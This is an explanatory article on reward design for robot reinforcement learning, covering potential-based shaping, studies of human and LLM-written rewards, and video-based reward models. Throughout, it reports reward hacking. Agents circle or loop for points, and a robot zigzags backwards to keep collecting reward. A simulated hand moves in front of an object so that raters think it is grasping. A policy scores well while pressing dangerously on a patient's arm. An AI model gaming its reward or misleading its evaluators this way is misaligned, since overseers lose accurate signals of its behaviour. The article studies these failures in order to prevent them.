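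More skill would not have stopped the bicycle from circling, because circling earns the highest score if there is enough time. The arm that held on to its brick, by contrast, would have scored higher by learning to stack. The obvious fix for the bicycle is to deduct a point for every metre it moves away from the goal, so that each lap earns 60 − 60 = 0.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this repair into a general theorem. Their method starts with a potential, written Φ, which assigns a number to every situation. It can be any measure of how promising a situation looks, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the robot moves from situation s to situation s′, the shaping reward is

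F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. According to the theorem, adding F to any reward function leaves the best policies unchanged. Every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the other way round.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Counting later rewards for less, the sum is

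[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other term in the middle. They cancel, leaving

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the robot started, so shaping changes the return of every policy from that start by the same amount. A policy that was better than another therefore stays better by the same margin.

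A closed loop ends in the same situation it started in. With γ = 1, the sum is Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0, so a lap earns nothing, whatever its shape and whatever the potential. With γ below 1, a small remainder is left. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single moves within a loop can still earn points. The theorem rules out a policy that raises its total by looping.

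Klassen illustrates this with a short line of positions leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, and with no time limit it eventually earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer instead gives successive positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back loses 4. A round trip then loses 2 points, the same as with no shaping.

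The theorem also shows how to fix the grasping reward. Let the potential be 0.25 while the arm holds the brick and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. The arm then earns 0.25 when it picks the brick up and loses 0.25 when it lets go. Holding on for 90 steps earns nothing more. When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero, so the arm loses its 0.25 whether or not it tried to stack. An attempt is therefore worthwhile with any chance of success, whereas in the earlier example it had to succeed 28 percent of the time.

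The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, which is easy to overlook. If the arm kept the 0.25 when time ran out, the progress rewards would no longer cancel to the same total in every episode, and episodes that ended with the brick in the gripper would receive more reward than those that ended with it on the table.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment works or how it gives rewards can't be sure any other form of shaping is safe. Someone who knows more about the task may find other safe forms. Robo-Dopamine, a recent system that estimates a robot's progress from camera images, relies on the theorem.

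### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem concerns which policy would score best, not how soon training finds it or whether it does. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple learner that keeps its values in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the initial guess at each situation's value. A more accurate guess leaves the learner less to correct. The ideal potential would be the true value of each situation under the best policy, but an engineer who already knew those values would have little need to train the robot.

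In practice, engineers use an estimate. Klassen describes an example from the 1999 paper in which an agent crosses a grid of squares, loses 1 point per step and moves in the intended direction about 80 percent of the time. From most squares, the agent gets about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step on average, so the estimated value of a square is minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

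Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. They trained a simulated agent to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with a single opening. The agent saw only a seven-by-seven patch. It earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no points.

One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. A third group of agents earned a bonus for getting closer in a straight line but lost nothing for moving away, the same mistake as with the bicycle. The table shows averages over ten runs with each reward.

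| Extra reward during training | Success after training | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential, straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential, shortest safe path | 93% | 28.9% |
| Bonus for approaching only | 0% | 7.7% |

The one-sided bonus failed in every run, both here and in an easier task with a wall instead of lava. The agents went in loops and collected about 11 points by the time limit, many times the reward for reaching the goal. With the potential based on the same straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 runs got past 10 percent success.

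Of the two potentials, only the one based on the shortest path made learning faster in the lava task. The difference between the straight-line potential and no extra reward was too small to be reliable. A straight line to the goal usually runs through the lava, while the shortest path leads to the opening, which the agents with no extra reward had trouble finding.

The deaths in the lava happened because the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. These potentials were negative everywhere else, so stepping into the lava raised the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, that step earned about 0.5 points under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The difference cancels out over a whole episode, so dying was never the best policy. But an agent early in training has not yet learned that, and on real hardware it could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

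Correct shaping sometimes hurt learning. In the easier task, with a smaller field of view, all ten runs without shaping learned to reach the goal, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting, which gave the agent a tiny reward for every step it spent far from the goal. They shifted the potential so that this reward became a small penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

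The experiments used small grids and a policy without memory, so the percentages won't carry over to a robot arm. The results do show that a reward function can be hard to learn from even when its best policy is the right one. The Lego arm had the same problem when it held on to its brick.

The theorem also doesn't help if the original reward is wrong. Suppose the program that decides whether the bricks are stacked also accepts a brick balanced upside down on the other one. If that is easier, it is the best policy under the original reward, and potential-based shaping preserves it. If the mistake about the brick's bottom face had been in a potential, flipping the brick would have earned 0.25 points once, a minor distraction from a stack worth 1 point per step. The same mistake in the test for success would have changed what the robot was training to do.

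### A robot that could not measure its progress

A potential also has to depend on something the robot can measure. This is easy in a simulator, but *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) used a real robot, built from a toy kit, that did all its learning on its own small computer. One of its tasks was to follow a marked path, and it earned reward for staying on the path. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right. None of these actions was meant to move it backwards, so it seemed that staying on the path would require travelling along it.

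But the robot could slowly zigzag backwards by alternating two manoeuvres. It learned to drive along the straight section at the start, back up, and drive along it again. This kept it on the path and earned it a steady reward, without the risk of losing the path in a bend.

The natural remedy would have been to reward the robot for its progress along the path. With position as a potential, backing up would have lost as much reward as driving forward had gained. However, the robot's few simple sensors could detect whether it was on the path but not how far along it was, so the designers instead added a reward for choosing the forward action. The chosen action was always available to the robot's computer, but the robot received this reward whether or not it made progress, even if it was pushing against a wall.

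### Starting episodes near success

Another way to help a robot find a sparse reward is to start each episode closer to it. If an untrained arm has a one-in-a-hundred chance of grasping a brick and the same chance of then stacking it, it will do both about once in 10,000 episodes. If it starts with the brick in its gripper, it will succeed about once in 100. Once the arm has learned to stack from that position, the value function assigns a high value to holding the brick, so training can reinforce a successful grasp as well.

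Popov and colleagues tried two versions of this idea. In the simpler one, some episodes started with both bricks on the table and others with one brick already in the gripper. This improved the results with every shaped reward. Even with points only for grasping and stacking, some runs now learned the whole task. But with points only for the finished stack, the arm still made no progress on the full task, probably because it was still too unlikely to pick up a brick by chance.

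In the other version, a controller that had already learned the task operated the arm for a random number of steps at the start of each episode, then handed over to the policy in training. Some episodes began just before the stack, some just after the grasp and some near the beginning of the task. With these starts and only the sparse reward, all the runs learned a robust policy within 1 million steps, about a tenth of what the best shaped reward had needed from ordinary starts. A million steps amounts to less than an hour of practice on 16 robots.

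The comparison is not quite fair, because somebody first had to produce a controller that could stack bricks. The starting positions could also come from a person demonstrating the task, or from a policy that has learned only part of it. Either way, some of the knowledge that shaping puts into the reward goes into the choice of starting positions instead. A badly chosen start may waste practice, but it is less likely than a mistake in the reward to create a new way to earn points, because the arm still gets its point only for a finished stack.

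A more recent method does without the trained controller. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) generate the starting positions automatically in a simulator. An episode can begin with the gripper away from the object, close to it or touching it, or holding it in the air, or with the object almost in its final place. To produce the last kind, the program puts the object where it belongs and then knocks it slightly loose. It discards physically impossible positions, and the robot practises from a random mixture of the rest.

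Nobody tells the robot in which order to pass through these positions. In training it first learned to succeed from starts near the goal and then from starts farther and farther away. It could also ignore positions that didn't help. When the task was to put a drawer into a cabinet, many episodes started with a firm grasp, but the robot learned to flip the drawer over and push it in without one.

The tasks included stacking one cube on another in a particular orientation, inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg. From ordinary starts in simulation, the trained policies succeeded about 95 percent of the time with the peg, 94 percent with the leg and 90 percent on a drawer task. Yin and colleagues compared the method with three others that used 100 successful demonstrations. Those methods made some progress when the objects always started in nearly the same place, but did poorly when the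 starting positions varied widely.

Besides the points for success, this reward included small terms for bringing the gripper near the object and the object near its goal, and penalties for jerky or unsafe movements, so the results don't show that varied starts can replace shaping altogether. But the researchers used the same reward for every task, and the exact weights of its terms made little difference. In the Lego study, by contrast, the arm learned to stack from ordinary starts only when the reward included distance terms.

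A simulator can easily vary the starting position of each attempt. It can place a peg halfway into a hole thousands of times a second. On a real robot, a person or another controller has to set up each starting position.

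## How people and language models write and revise rewards

Yin and colleagues used one reward for all their tasks, but engineers usually write a reward for a particular task and then rewrite it several times. For brick stacking, they might write a reward, train a policy and find that the arm holds on to its brick, as DeepMind's did. They might then lower the grasping reward, add a penalty for jerky movements, train again and find that the arm barely moves. After a few more rounds, they see behaviour they like and stop.

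In this cycle, the engineers judge each reward function by the policy it produces. They need a separate measure of success for this, called the task score, such as the share of episodes that end with a stack. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 percent of the 24 practitioners surveyed had used trial and error to design their latest reward.

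### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people do this to see how well it works. Most were PhD students, and all had used or researched reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to train a simulated agent, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results.

The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and then has to go back to the water. The intended task is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numbers for the reward, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

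A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 percent of participants added shaping. The researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted reward. For 53 percent of participants, that policy failed at the intended task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Many of these rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

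One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. If the food is nine steps away, the agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way there, gains about 10 by eating for ten steps, and loses 9 on the way back because it is hungry and thirsty. That is roughly 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water, it is thirsty about a tenth of the time and earns roughly 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. On most trips it would also get thirsty before reaching the food and have to turn back.

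The participant had ranked the four situations by how good each seemed, and 83 percent of the group reasoned this way. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, although training increases this total, called the return.

Even a reward that describes the task correctly may work with only one algorithm. Under one reward, agents trained with DDQN, a method that learns a value for each action, averaged about 46 steps per episode without hunger, while those trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, averaged close to zero. The gap was smaller but still clear in a repeat with 30 runs. The researchers also ranked 107 rewards by the results they produced, and the rankings for different algorithms were mostly unrelated. They could check for this problem in the rewards of 22 participants, 15 of whom had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm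 than the one they submitted.

An hour on a toy problem is very different from months of work on a robot, and professional engineers may catch more of their mistakes. But a robot's reward often has a dozen terms, and the best policy under that reward is usually impossible to calculate, so nobody can check the reward as Booth and colleagues did.

The rewards that worked only in some arrangements support an earlier proposal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and act cautiously in unfamiliar situations, where the same reward could mean several things.

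### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published rewards have similar problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Bradley Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks of their own to rewards from research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of the rewards. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Without these details, a reader can't work out which driving style would score best.

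Another check is whether the reward accidentally encourages unwanted behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that checking this by hand is impractical for anything as complex as traffic, and it found no comprehensive automatic method in the literature. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. This measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they really think.

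### Eureka: a language model takes over the cycle

In 2023, researchers at the chip maker Nvidia and several universities handed the revisions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) call their system *Eureka*, and it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the program can measure, such as joint angles and object positions. Any existing reward is left out.
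2. It writes 16 candidate rewards as short Python programs.
3. The system trains a policy with each candidate in simulation and calculates its task score.
4. It keeps the best candidate and records how the score and each term of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads these figures and writes 16 new versions of the best reward. It may rescale a term, rewrite it or drop it.

Each search tries 80 rewards over five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches for each task. The figures for each term matter because a low score doesn't show which part of the reward is at fault. If a term's value stays flat throughout training, for example, the policy isn't learning anything from it. Without these figures, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

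Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, from walking to passing objects between two robot hands. Its rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of the tasks. The average improvement was 52 percent, after adjusting for the tasks' different scales. Eureka had an advantage because it chose its rewards using the same score that decided the comparison, but the human-written rewards also had one because the training settings had been tuned to suit them.

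### A robot that walked only in simulation

A high score in simulation can come from movements that no real motor could sustain, so a search that selects rewards only by score tends to favour those without safety terms, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka*, a follow-up designed for real robots. They added safety instructions to the task description. For a four-legged robot running at 2 metres per second, the instructions were to keep the torso steady at a height of about 0.34 metres, move the legs smoothly and keep the joints away from their limits. GPT-4 also chose how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training, so that the policy would cope with conditions that the simulator reproduces inaccurately.

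The researchers then ran the policies on a real Unitree Go1 robot on a five-metre track.

| Reward | Variation of physical properties | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 m/s |
| Eureka, no safety instructions | None | 0 m/s |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 m/s |
| DrEureka | Chosen by people | 1.35 m/s |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4 | 1.66 m/s |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, so the safety instructions explain why one robot ran and the other didn't move forward at all. The Eureka reward already penalized jerky actions and rotation, but it included nothing about torso height or joint limits. With the same physical variation, GPT-4's reward did about as well as the human one (first and fourth rows), so most of DrEureka's lead over the human design came from its choice of physical variation.

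### The successors

Researchers have since proposed many changes to the cycle. REvolve keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, and in its original form, people rank the results by comparing videos. RF-Agent explores revisions as branches of a tree, so it can return to an earlier idea. RDA replaces the task score with a vision-language model that looks at images of the robot's attempt. LIMEN also uses the language model to select which measurements the policy receives.

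*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compared six of these methods, including Eureka, on up to 21 simulated tasks. All six used Claude Opus 5, and all but one trained 40 policies per search. REvolve did best overall of the six, and the others were hard to tell apart. The paper also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. The researchers combined several simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall.

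Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most revisions only changed the weights of existing terms. The search found rewards that trained better policies, but the rewards did not generally become more like the benchmarks' hand-written ones. Better policies therefore don't show that the rewards matched the designers' intent more closely.

### What the search can't correct

The cycle now needs far less human work and can catch some of the mistakes in Booth's study. If the tests included food and water in opposite corners, a reward that kept the agent at the water would get a low task score, and the search would drop it. The rewards still depend on one algorithm, because the search scores each of them by how well it works with a particular training method.

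The larger problem is the score itself. If F is the task score, the search looks for the reward R that makes

F(policy trained with R)

as large as possible. A mistake in F affects the choice among all the candidates in every round, and a better search will exploit it more thoroughly. The score also outweighs the written instructions. For one of Eureka's door tasks, the official description asks for an open door to be closed, but the score counts a success when the door handles are far apart, which means that the door is open. A reward that followed the description would have lost.

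More often the score measures the goal correctly but doesn't account for how the robot reaches it. *A Bird's-Eye View* includes a simulated robot that scratches an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward, yet at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain. That reward includes a term for contact force, but the penalty for a brief, dangerous push was presumably small compared with the reward the policy received over the rest of the episode.

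Nine of the 67 filmed attempts by a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl earned more than 75 percent of the reward needed for success. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed wildly. To test whether the training was at fault, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned similar rewards, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward.

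Across all the tasks rated for naturalness, raters thought the robot had largely or fully done the job in 75 clips, and 11 of these (15 percent) looked clearly unnatural. The raters were two of the study's authors, and they agreed less about naturalness than about success, so the percentage is only a rough guide. It also doesn't separate behavior that may be harmless, such as an odd gait, from harmful behavior, such as putting 3,000 newtons of force on a patient's arm.

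### Feedback and safety terms

One option is to have a person give feedback between rounds again. Ma and colleagues tried this with Eureka on a simulated humanoid learning to run. After each round, GPT-4 received a person's comments in everyday language instead of training figures. The resulting robot ran a little more slowly but with a steadier gait, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the version trained for speed alone. This works for faults that people can see, but on the tasks with simulated patients, human raters' judgements of success agreed only weakly with the benchmark score, partly because the video didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient.

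The other option is to state the limits in advance, as in DrEureka. This requires choosing the weights carefully, because a safety penalty that outweighs everything else can produce a robot that hardly moves. The language model may also lack information it needs. When the researchers used DrEureka to teach the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, they told GPT-4 to penalise movements that might burn out the motors. They also had to tell it to multiply any torque penalty by about 0.00001, because the simulator's code didn't show how large the torque values would be.

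For the scratching robot, someone would have to decide how much force a patient's arm can safely take, and the score would have to reject any attempt that exceeded this limit even once. If the score used only an average over the episode, the search could still choose a reward that produced the same dangerous push.

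## Rewards judged from camera images

The rewards that GPT-4 wrote for Eureka relied on exact numbers from a simulator, which aren't available in a real kitchen. A robot there can measure its own joints, but it has only camera images to tell where a shirt's collar is or how full a cup is. Engineers can attach markers to a brick and track them with extra cameras, but that takes new equipment for each object. Nobody has a simple formula for how well a shirt is folded, either.

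In Physical Intelligence's experiments, a person judged each attempt instead. This works, but someone has to watch every episode, and the judgement usually comes only at the end. A reward model is a trained network that takes over the job. It receives the video so far and a written instruction, such as "fold the towel", and returns a score:

R(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ, z) = estimated progress at step t, usually between 0 and 1

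Here o₁ to oₜ are the camera images and z is the instruction. The training program uses these scores as rewards, either alone or together with a person's judgment of whether the robot succeeded. The score is still a proxy reward, and a reward model's mistakes are harder to find by inspection than those in a hand-written formula because the model consists of millions or billions of learned numbers.

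### Success, comparisons and progress

The simplest reward model is a success classifier. Engineers collect images of finished and unfinished tasks and train a network to output 1 for finished and 0 for unfinished. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice on real robots. The classifier saves the human judge's time, but the reward remains sparse, so a long task is as hard to complete by chance as it was for the Lego arm.

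Another kind of reward model learns from human comparisons. People watch two short clips and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model until it usually scores the preferred clips higher. Choosing between two clumsy attempts is easier than rating each out of 100. However, people have to make new comparisons for every new task.

Progress models need less human work because they learn from recorded demonstrations, where time can serve as a label. In a successful video of T frames, frame t is roughly t/T of the way to the goal. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a network to make the following quantity as small as possible:

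Σₜ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)²

The first sum is large when the score for a successful video differs from t/T. The second sum uses a video o′ of a different task, which should score zero throughout. Without the second sum, the network could ignore the instruction and reward any competent movement.

Demonstrations almost always end in success, so a network trained on them alone may give high scores to failures too. ReWiND makes artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. Suppose a video of an arm picking up a cup has 100 frames. The program cuts it at frame 60, just after the grasp, and adds the previous 20 frames in reverse order. The arm now seems to take hold of the cup and lose it again. The target score climbs to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. If the program cuts the video at frame i, the extra term in the objective is

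Σₜ (R(o₁…oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁…oᵢ₋ₜ, z) − (i − t)/T)²

The network could also take the shortcut of counting frames and raising the score steadily whatever the arm does. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues mark only the first frame with its position in the video. When they marked every frame, the scores followed successful videos of new tasks more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79. But the network got worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, and the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Removing the reversed videos reduced this second correlation to 0.56.

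An hour of practice with ReWiND's scores raised a real two-armed robot's average success rate on five tasks from 12 to 68 percent. A person still had to signal when the robot had succeeded. The range of scores varied between new tasks, so no single threshold could show that a task was finished.

### Large models as judges

Vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text, can answer questions about a picture. Generative Value Learning (GVL) uses such a model to judge progress on a task, without training the model further. GVL shows the model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks how complete the task is in each one. Shuffling makes it harder for the model to score later frames higher simply because they come later.

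Other systems fine-tune a vision-language model on robot videos. RoboReward, for example, learns to give scores from 1 to 5. Its training data includes artificial failures, made by pairing videos with instructions that the robot in the video did not carry out.

Robo-Dopamine compares two moments in an attempt, using images from several cameras and pictures of the start and the goal. It expresses a step forward as a share of the distance still to go, and a step backward as a share of the distance already covered. A rise in progress from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as +0.5, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. The estimated progress stays between 0 and 1 however many steps the program combines. Tan and colleagues trained the model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people.

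*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also learns from real failures, which are plentiful in robotics laboratories but hard to label. If an arm lifts a cup, drops it and then picks up the wrong one, it is hard to say how much progress it has made at each moment. Robometer therefore learns three things together: progress on successful videos, whether the task is finished, and which of two videos is better. The comparisons need no new human judgements, because a successful attempt is better than a failed one at the same task. The training data contained over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people.

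The researchers used Robometer to improve π0, an earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, with DSRL, a method that leaves π0 unchanged and trains a small network to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its movements. Within 45 minutes, success on one task rose from 20 to 85 percent. With RoboReward supplying the reward instead, it reached 55 percent. RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, and that score ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

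### The hand in front of the object

The best-known failure of this kind dates from 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots on human comparisons of video clips. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping. The people watching preferred these clips, the reward model learned their preference, and training made the behaviour more common. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

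The reward model could have learned the human judgements perfectly and still produced this result, because the judgements were wrong. A camera image is flat, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it, whether a person or a network is judging.

### High scores during spills and collisions

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested how well three current reward models agree with people. They used videos from RoboArena, where evaluators at several sites run robot policies on real hardware and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The videos covered 723 tasks, with two to six attempts at each. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, the researchers checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluators did. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

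The models were ReWiND, GVL with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, and Robo-Dopamine. On pick-and-place tasks, they ordered between 72 and 77 percent of the pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s when the robot had to turn objects or pour, and to between 52 and 62 percent when it had to use a tool. The overall decline is clear, but the figures for hard tasks are less certain because the test included only 47 tasks with tools and 30 with pouring, compared with 427 pick-and-place tasks.

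Tian and colleagues recorded one video on their own robot, where the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another video, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some beside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising during the spill.

The training data helps explain this. In successful demonstrations, a lid moving towards the table is a reliable sign of progress, and demonstrators rarely knock over bowls on the way. Reversed videos teach the model that progress can be lost, but they don't contain spills or collisions either.

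Tian and colleagues then included examples of failure in GVL's prompt. Written descriptions alone made little difference. Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, where the robot might miss an object or take the wrong one. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10 percent, but only when the prompt also included examples with a score for each moment. The researchers obtained these scores by sampling GVL's own answers and keeping those that agreed with the human preference.

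This experiment only partly supports the paper's call for more recordings of bad behaviour. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains don't show whether failures at one task help a model judge another. The researchers also didn't train a robot with the improved scores.

### Four ways to record a failure

In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) retrained a reward model on failures, then used it to train a real robot arm. They also compared the cost of different kinds of failure. The five tasks were putting a spoon on a plate, putting a roll of tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring out a cup and stacking cups.

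| Source of failures | How the researchers recorded an episode | Episodes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Guided arm | A person moved the arm through a failure by hand, reset the objects and had the arm repeat the movement on camera | 5 |
| Robot's own attempts | π0 tried the task | About 20 |
| Human video | A person failed at the task on purpose, without a robot | 20 |
| Simulation | A program disturbed a successful attempt in a simulated copy of the scene | 30 |

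Guiding the arm took the most work, because every failure required two rounds on the robot. Collecting the robot's own attempts took about half as much work. Human videos took much less, and once the simulated scene existed, further failures took almost no work. The simulation program could, for example, make the gripper let go too early or stop halfway to the goal.

Each episode received a credit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. People assigned the credits for the first three sources, and the simulator assigned its own automatically. The researchers fine-tuned a separate version of Robometer on each source, keeping the successful demonstrations the same. They then tested the versions on 250 new episodes with human labels, 50 for each task. These episodes came from two policies that had not supplied any of the failures.

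With five episodes per task, all four sources improved Robometer's judgements. The guided failures helped most. Human videos improved its ranking of attempts more than the robot's own failures did, even though the videos showed a hand instead of a gripper.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also tried putting five examples in GVL's prompt, which barely changed its scores. Tian and colleagues had earlier measured gains from adding examples, but the two groups used GVL differently. Thiruvenkadam's group used the older GPT-4o and gave it one score for each whole example, whereas Tian's group saw the largest gains with GPT-5 and a score for each moment.

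More data did not always help. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task worked about as well as five guided failures, but twenty left Robometer worse than it was without fine-tuning. Simulated failures also helped at up to ten per task but hurt performance at 25 to 30. The larger sets came with longer training, so the cause could be the extra training rather than the extra episodes.

With five simulated failures per task, objects without surface textures worked as well as a detailed reconstruction of the room, but with ten, only the detailed reconstruction helped.

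### Cups that were already stacked

The practice experiments used three of the tasks: stacking cups, pouring and removing the lid. The researchers trained π0 with DSRL, as Liang and colleagues had done, using either the original Robometer or one of the four adapted versions. The reward combined Robometer's progress score with a person's judgement of success. After training, evaluators tested each policy in 20 trials from matched starting positions, without knowing which one it was.

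With the original model, practice lowered π0's success rate at stacking cups from 45 percent to 5 percent. The scene included some cups that were already stacked, and Robometer scored it at about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. The reward also included the person's correct judgement of success throughout, but this was not enough to make up for the misleading scores along the way.

The original model showed a similar weakness on pouring. In one failed attempt that people had scored 0.4, the model's score rose to 0.77 just because the cup was moving. Training with this model led to 35 percent success at pouring, compared with 60 percent for the version adapted on simulated failures. On the lid task, which was easier, the original model led to 80 percent success and the adapted ones to between 70 and 100 percent.

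Across the three tasks, average success was 40 percent with the original Robometer and between 60 and 73.3 percent with the adapted versions. The version adapted with guided failures had the highest average, but human videos and simulation came close enough that a laboratory with little robot time could reasonably start with either. The original's average was low partly because of the collapse on the cups, so the improvement would probably be smaller in scenes that the original model judged well.

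### Why a better judge may not train a better robot

Testing a reward model on recorded videos takes much less work than training a robot with it. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues checked how well a reward model's accuracy on videos predicts the robot's success after training, using the 15 combinations of reward model and task they had tried on the robot. The correlation with success after training was 0.40 for accuracy at ranking attempts and 0.24 for accuracy at detecting success, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none.

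Fifteen combinations are too few to measure a correlation precisely. By a standard calculation, the true value behind the 0.40 could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.76, so there may be no relationship. The test did identify the worst case before anyone trained a robot with it, since Robometer's scores for the cups were poor on both measures.

There are good reasons to expect a loose relationship. The recorded videos came from other policies, whereas a robot in training keeps changing its behaviour and moves towards whatever earns high scores, including situations that the model misjudges. A model that judges 95 percent of ordinary attempts correctly can still train a robot badly if practice leads the robot to the other 5 percent, and harder optimisation makes this more likely. The test also averaged the scores over each video, which can hide a badly timed reward. Finally, the researchers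 had picked the adapted versions for their good results on recorded videos, so the comparison included few poor ones, and a narrow range of scores makes a correlation harder to detect.

The success rates are uncertain too. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, its rate is 60 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

The difference between 35 and 60 percent at pouring could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 18 to 57 percent for 7 successes in 20 and about 39 to 78 percent for 12 in 20, so the two overlap. The fall from 45 to 5 percent on the cups is much harder to explain by chance. If the robot's true success rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons.

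The averages rest on 60 trials each and are more reliable. The original Robometer led to 24 successes, and the adapted versions to between 36 and 44. The gap between 24 and 44 is too large to be luck, but the gap between 36 and 44 could be, so the results don't establish which source of failures is best. The published settings also list only one random seed for the practice runs. Twenty trials measure how well one trained policy performs, but not how much the result might change if the researchers trained it again.

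### Failure data and doubtful matches

Liang and colleagues measured how much training on failures helps when a model has far more data. They trained versions of Robometer with and without failures and tested each on robots and scenes from outside the training set. The scores from a version that learned only progress had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Learning from comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. On successful videos, all three versions followed progress about equally well, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.95, so a test that used only successes would have missed the improvement.

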